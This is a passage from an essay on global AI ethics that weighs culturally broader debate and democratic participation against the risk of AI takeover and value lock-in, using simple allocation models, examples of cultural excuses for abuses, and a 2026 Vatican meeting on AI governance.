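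The claim about right answers relies partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups of problem-solvers did better than groups whose members were individually more able. But everyone in their model has the same goal and recognises a better solution when somebody finds one. The model fits a search for security flaws quite well, but not a dispute over how much freedom to give up for safety, where people disagree about what would count as better. The argument that the future is a communal project doesn't have this weakness, because people can have a right to take part in a decision even if they don't improve it.

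Democracy and cultural breadth can also exist without each other. American voters could accept a risk that falls mainly on Ghanaians, and a committee of philosophers from every continent could be culturally diverse even if nobody had chosen its members. Because AI's dangers cross borders, sharing authority over them requires both democracy and cultural breadth.

### From lock-in to breadth

Under the priority argument, singularity scenarios compete with a culturally broader debate. But the possibility of value lock-in makes these scenarios a reason to have that debate, because if machines might fix one set of values permanently, it matters much more whose values they carry.

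Suppose an ordinary AI guideline omits a cultural tradition, and its publisher will correct the omission after five years. If there is a 1 per cent chance that powerful AI locks in the guideline's values before then, and they last for 10,000 years, the tradition's expected exclusion rises from 5 years to about 105 (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000). The numbers are invented, and a sceptic about lock-in such as Hanson would use a much smaller chance. But someone who wants a broader debate because of the risk of lock-in can't also dismiss singularity scenarios as a myth.

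A culturally broader debate helps only if AI acts on the values people give it, rather than taking over with goals nobody chose. Suppose the value of the future is the chance that people keep control multiplied by the quality of the values they then apply, on a scale from 0 to 1. Improving those values from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the value of the future if the chance of keeping control is 50 per cent, and 0.18 if it is 90 per cent. Research on controlling AI and a broader debate about values therefore make each other more valuable.

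Lock-in would be dangerous even if the values came from every culture. A superintelligence that gave equal weight to Catholic, Confucian and Yoruba ethics as people understood them in 2026 would preserve the mistakes of all three. People from many traditions should therefore help decide whether anyone may make values permanent, as well as which values machines follow now.

### What a broader public might choose

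People who want to share authority over the agenda can't assume they know the result, because a broader public might put catastrophic risk first. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, and experts often complain that people are too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Discussion can increase this caution, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have called for sweeping policies, including laws against destroying ecosystems.

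The message tests in the United States seem to contradict this, because existential risk came last. But the participants chose between short messages, without hearing evidence or talking to each other. After several weekends with experts on both sides, a group of randomly chosen citizens might rank the risks differently.

The public might also want AI sooner. In the Ipsos poll, people in China and Indonesia were much more positive about AI products than Americans were. A world assembly with seats in proportion to population could easily be more enthusiastic about AI than the Western ethicists who had called for the assembly. Anyone who would ignore the assembly because its members worried about superintelligence, or welcomed it, doesn't really want the assembly to have authority.

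### Dividing 100 units of effort

A government that knows which concern matters most doesn't always have to spend everything on it. Suppose it has 100 units of effort and gives preventing an AI takeover nine times as much weight as broadening the debate. If returns are constant, each unit spent on a concern does as much good as the one before. Each unit spent on preventing a takeover therefore does nine times as much good as one spent on broadening the debate, so the government should spend all 100 on preventing a takeover.

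But returns usually diminish. The first interpreter at a meeting lets people speak who otherwise couldn't, while the fiftieth makes little difference. A simple model of this is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, so going from 1 unit to 2 helps as much as going from 40 to 80.

If the government spends *x* units on preventing a takeover and the rest on breadth, the total good is 9 ln *x* + ln(100 − *x*). One more unit adds about 9/*x* if spent on prevention and 1/(100 − *x*) if spent on breadth. The best division makes these equal, because otherwise the government could do more good by moving a unit between them. They are equal when *x* is 90, so breadth gets 10 units, although it has only one ninth of the other concern's weight.

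This model gives slightly too much to small concerns. It makes the first fraction of a unit spent on any concern immensely valuable, so every concern gets something. The last column of the table instead shows the results if other people have already spent one unit on each concern.

| Weight of takeover compared with breadth | Units for breadth, constant returns | Units for breadth, logarithmic returns | Units for breadth if others have already spent one unit on each |
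|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any division is equally good | 50 | 50 |
| 3 times | 0 | 25 | 24.5 |
| 9 times | 0 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 99 times | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 999 times | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the last column, breadth gets nothing once takeover is weighted at least 101 times as heavily. Diminishing returns therefore protect a smaller concern when the weights are moderately unequal, but they do little for it when someone counts 10¹⁶ future lives toward the larger one.

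The same calculation applies to people who think a broader debate matters more. If they give it nine times the weight of preventing a takeover, they should still leave 10 units for preventing one. Some projects also have a minimum cost. If an international inspectorate needs 20 units to work, giving it 10 achieves nothing, and the government should either fund it in full or spend the units elsewhere.

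### When time is short

People have argued about ethics for thousands of years without settling it. If Christiano's forecast is right, an AI takeover could come within three years, so a government that waited for agreement among the world's traditions would act too late.

But sharing authority doesn't require agreement on all of ethics. A citizens' assembly on one question can finish in a few months. If that is too slow, a government can act at once and let a broader body review the decision later. For example, an emergency limit on training new models could lapse after a year unless an international assembly renewed it. Some decisions leave no time to consult anyone. If a company's AI agent is attacking a power grid, the company should switch it off immediately.

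Urgency is also a reason to be careful about who holds power. Cremer and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger by taking emergency powers that later become permanent. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act provided a basis for mass surveillance for years afterwards. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and countries that grant such powers may differ in other ways. Still, governments could use fear of extinction to justify almost any emergency power, so setting an expiry date on these powers is especially useful.

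### Relativism and cultural excuses

Another objection is that taking every culture's values seriously leads to moral relativism, the view that actions are right or wrong only by the standards of a particular culture. A relativist couldn't say that the Saudi travel app wronged women if Saudi culture approved of it. They also couldn't criticise a Californian company for ignoring the rest of the world if Californian culture approved of that, so relativism undermines the case for a broader debate too.

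The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, looks for a position between relativism, which leaves cultures no basis for criticising one another, and a rigid universalism that could impose one culture's values on the rest. He draws on Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who defended ethical pluralism, the view that several moral traditions can each contribute sound guidance without being reduced to one. Pluralists expect to find some shared values through dialogue, rather than fixing them beforehand, and they let people put those values into practice in different ways.

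Universalists could reply that people everywhere have similar needs. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethic based on human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. Coeckelbergh answers that such words may not settle much. He cites an article by Rueda and colleagues, which points out that people have invoked dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Nina, her daughter and the robot's manufacturer could all appeal to dignity.

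Pluralists can't be completely neutral either. The dialogue they want requires people to listen to each other with respect, and a government that imprisons its critics rejects that. Pluralists have to say that such a government is wrong, but they can do so without claiming that their own culture is right about everything else.

Governments can also use culture dishonestly. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes how they can claim that the local culture has no concept of some value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Many people answer such excuses by appealing to human rights, which are supposed to apply everywhere. Wong thinks defenders of this approach to AI have neglected culture, and that the approach needs cultural values for philosophical and practical reasons. One practical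 reason may be that a court in Jakarta will find it easier to enforce a right that Indonesians regard as their own than one they associate with a former colonial power.

Governments can't use culture to excuse every abuse equally well. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments accused of arbitrary killing, slavery or genocide seldom defend themselves by appealing to culture. Culture plays a larger part in disputes about other rights, but even these are often about which rights should take priority, not what the rights are. A ministry might plausibly say that its citizens value public safety more than private phone records, but not that they don't object to autonomous weapons killing them by mistake.

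Outsiders can tell a real cultural difference from an excuse by checking whether the people who lose from a practice can reject it in public without punishment. The Saudi women who protested against the travel app had a better claim to be heard about it than the officials who ran it. Outsiders can also check whether a government accepts the parts of its tradition that restrain it. A government that cites Confucian harmony to justify surveillance, but jails people who criticise its ministers, ignores the Confucian duty to object when rulers do wrong.

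### Consultation without power

A broader debate could also change nothing. A company might consult scholars from Accra and Bangkok, publicize their involvement, and then release the model it had already planned. The consultation might even do harm by making the decision look more legitimate than it was.

Gwagwa and Mollema recognise this problem. They think calls for public participation in AI are too fragmented to counter the power of the largest companies, and smaller countries would do better to pool their interests within an international framework. Suppose a company earns 1 per cent of its revenue in each of 20 countries, and all of them want patients to have a right of appeal against its medical model. If one country refuses to buy the model without that right, the company can afford to lose the sale. If all 20 refuse together, it stands to lose a fifth of its revenue and will probably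 agree. The company could try to divide them by offering a few countries a discount, so they would need a binding agreement to buy together.

Coeckelbergh is pessimistic about cooperation on a larger scale, because nationalism and rivalry make governments less willing to listen to one another. He suggests a practical argument in case moral ones fail. Thomas Hobbes argued that people accept a government because life without one would be violent and miserable for everybody. States could accept a few common rules on AI for a similar reason, without agreeing on morality. Coeckelbergh also mentions Sætra's argument that this reasoning supports a world government. A few common rules would carry less risk of lock-in than a world government.

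### Agreeing for different reasons

People from different traditions can also reach the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommend, accepting the same decision for different reasons. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who coined the term, described the reverse too, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Many AI guidelines take this form, including the Chinese and Indian documents that both endorse privacy. Agreement on a particular rule is more useful to a regulator, because companies then know what they have to do.

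People with different ethical views can vote for the same rule about AI without convincing one another. One such rule is that no AI system may end a patient's treatment unless a doctor can overturn the decision. A liberal might support it because patients have a right to challenge decisions about their lives. A Confucian might want someone in authority who can hear an objection, and a follower of Ubuntu might think that decisions about care should be made within a relationship between people. Someone who fears an AI takeover might support the rule to keep people in the habit of overruling machines.

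Such agreements can break down when circumstances change. If AI systems made far fewer mistakes than doctors, people who had supported the rule only to prevent mistakes would have reason to drop it, while the follower of Ubuntu would not. Incompletely theorised agreements therefore suit rules that people can revise, and would be a bad basis for locking anything in. They also tend to leave out concerns that only one party has. For example, the people most worried about Congolese cobalt miners might find no other party willing to include that concern in the agreement.

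A meeting at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 brought together people with very different reasons for concern about AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, sponsored it with the Future of Life Institute, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that AI developers want to build superhuman machines that could kill everyone, while the academy's president spoke of keeping AI in the service of the human person and the common good, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. The participants would have to settle on a particular measure to turn this shared concern into an incompletely theorised agreement.

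Pope Leo XIV (2026) said in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI. He said they now need institutions, especially international ones, that can put those principles into practice, and called this perhaps the most urgent challenge. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies.

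If the Pope is right, more discussion of principles shouldn't come first, even if it includes more traditions. The repetition in existing guidelines gives him some support. But not all the principles are settled. In the same speech, Leo said that machines are tools, not persons, and warned that giving them rights could obscure human responsibility. The Indigenous writers who ask whether AI could be kin would want to discuss that further, as would a Buddhist who believes everything has Buddha-nature.

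Institutions also have to interpret the principles they apply. Leo said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control, and he urged states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. If an inspector finds an officer approving 50 targets an hour on a machine's recommendation, somebody has to decide whether that is effective control, and the people who live where the weapons are used should have a vote on it.
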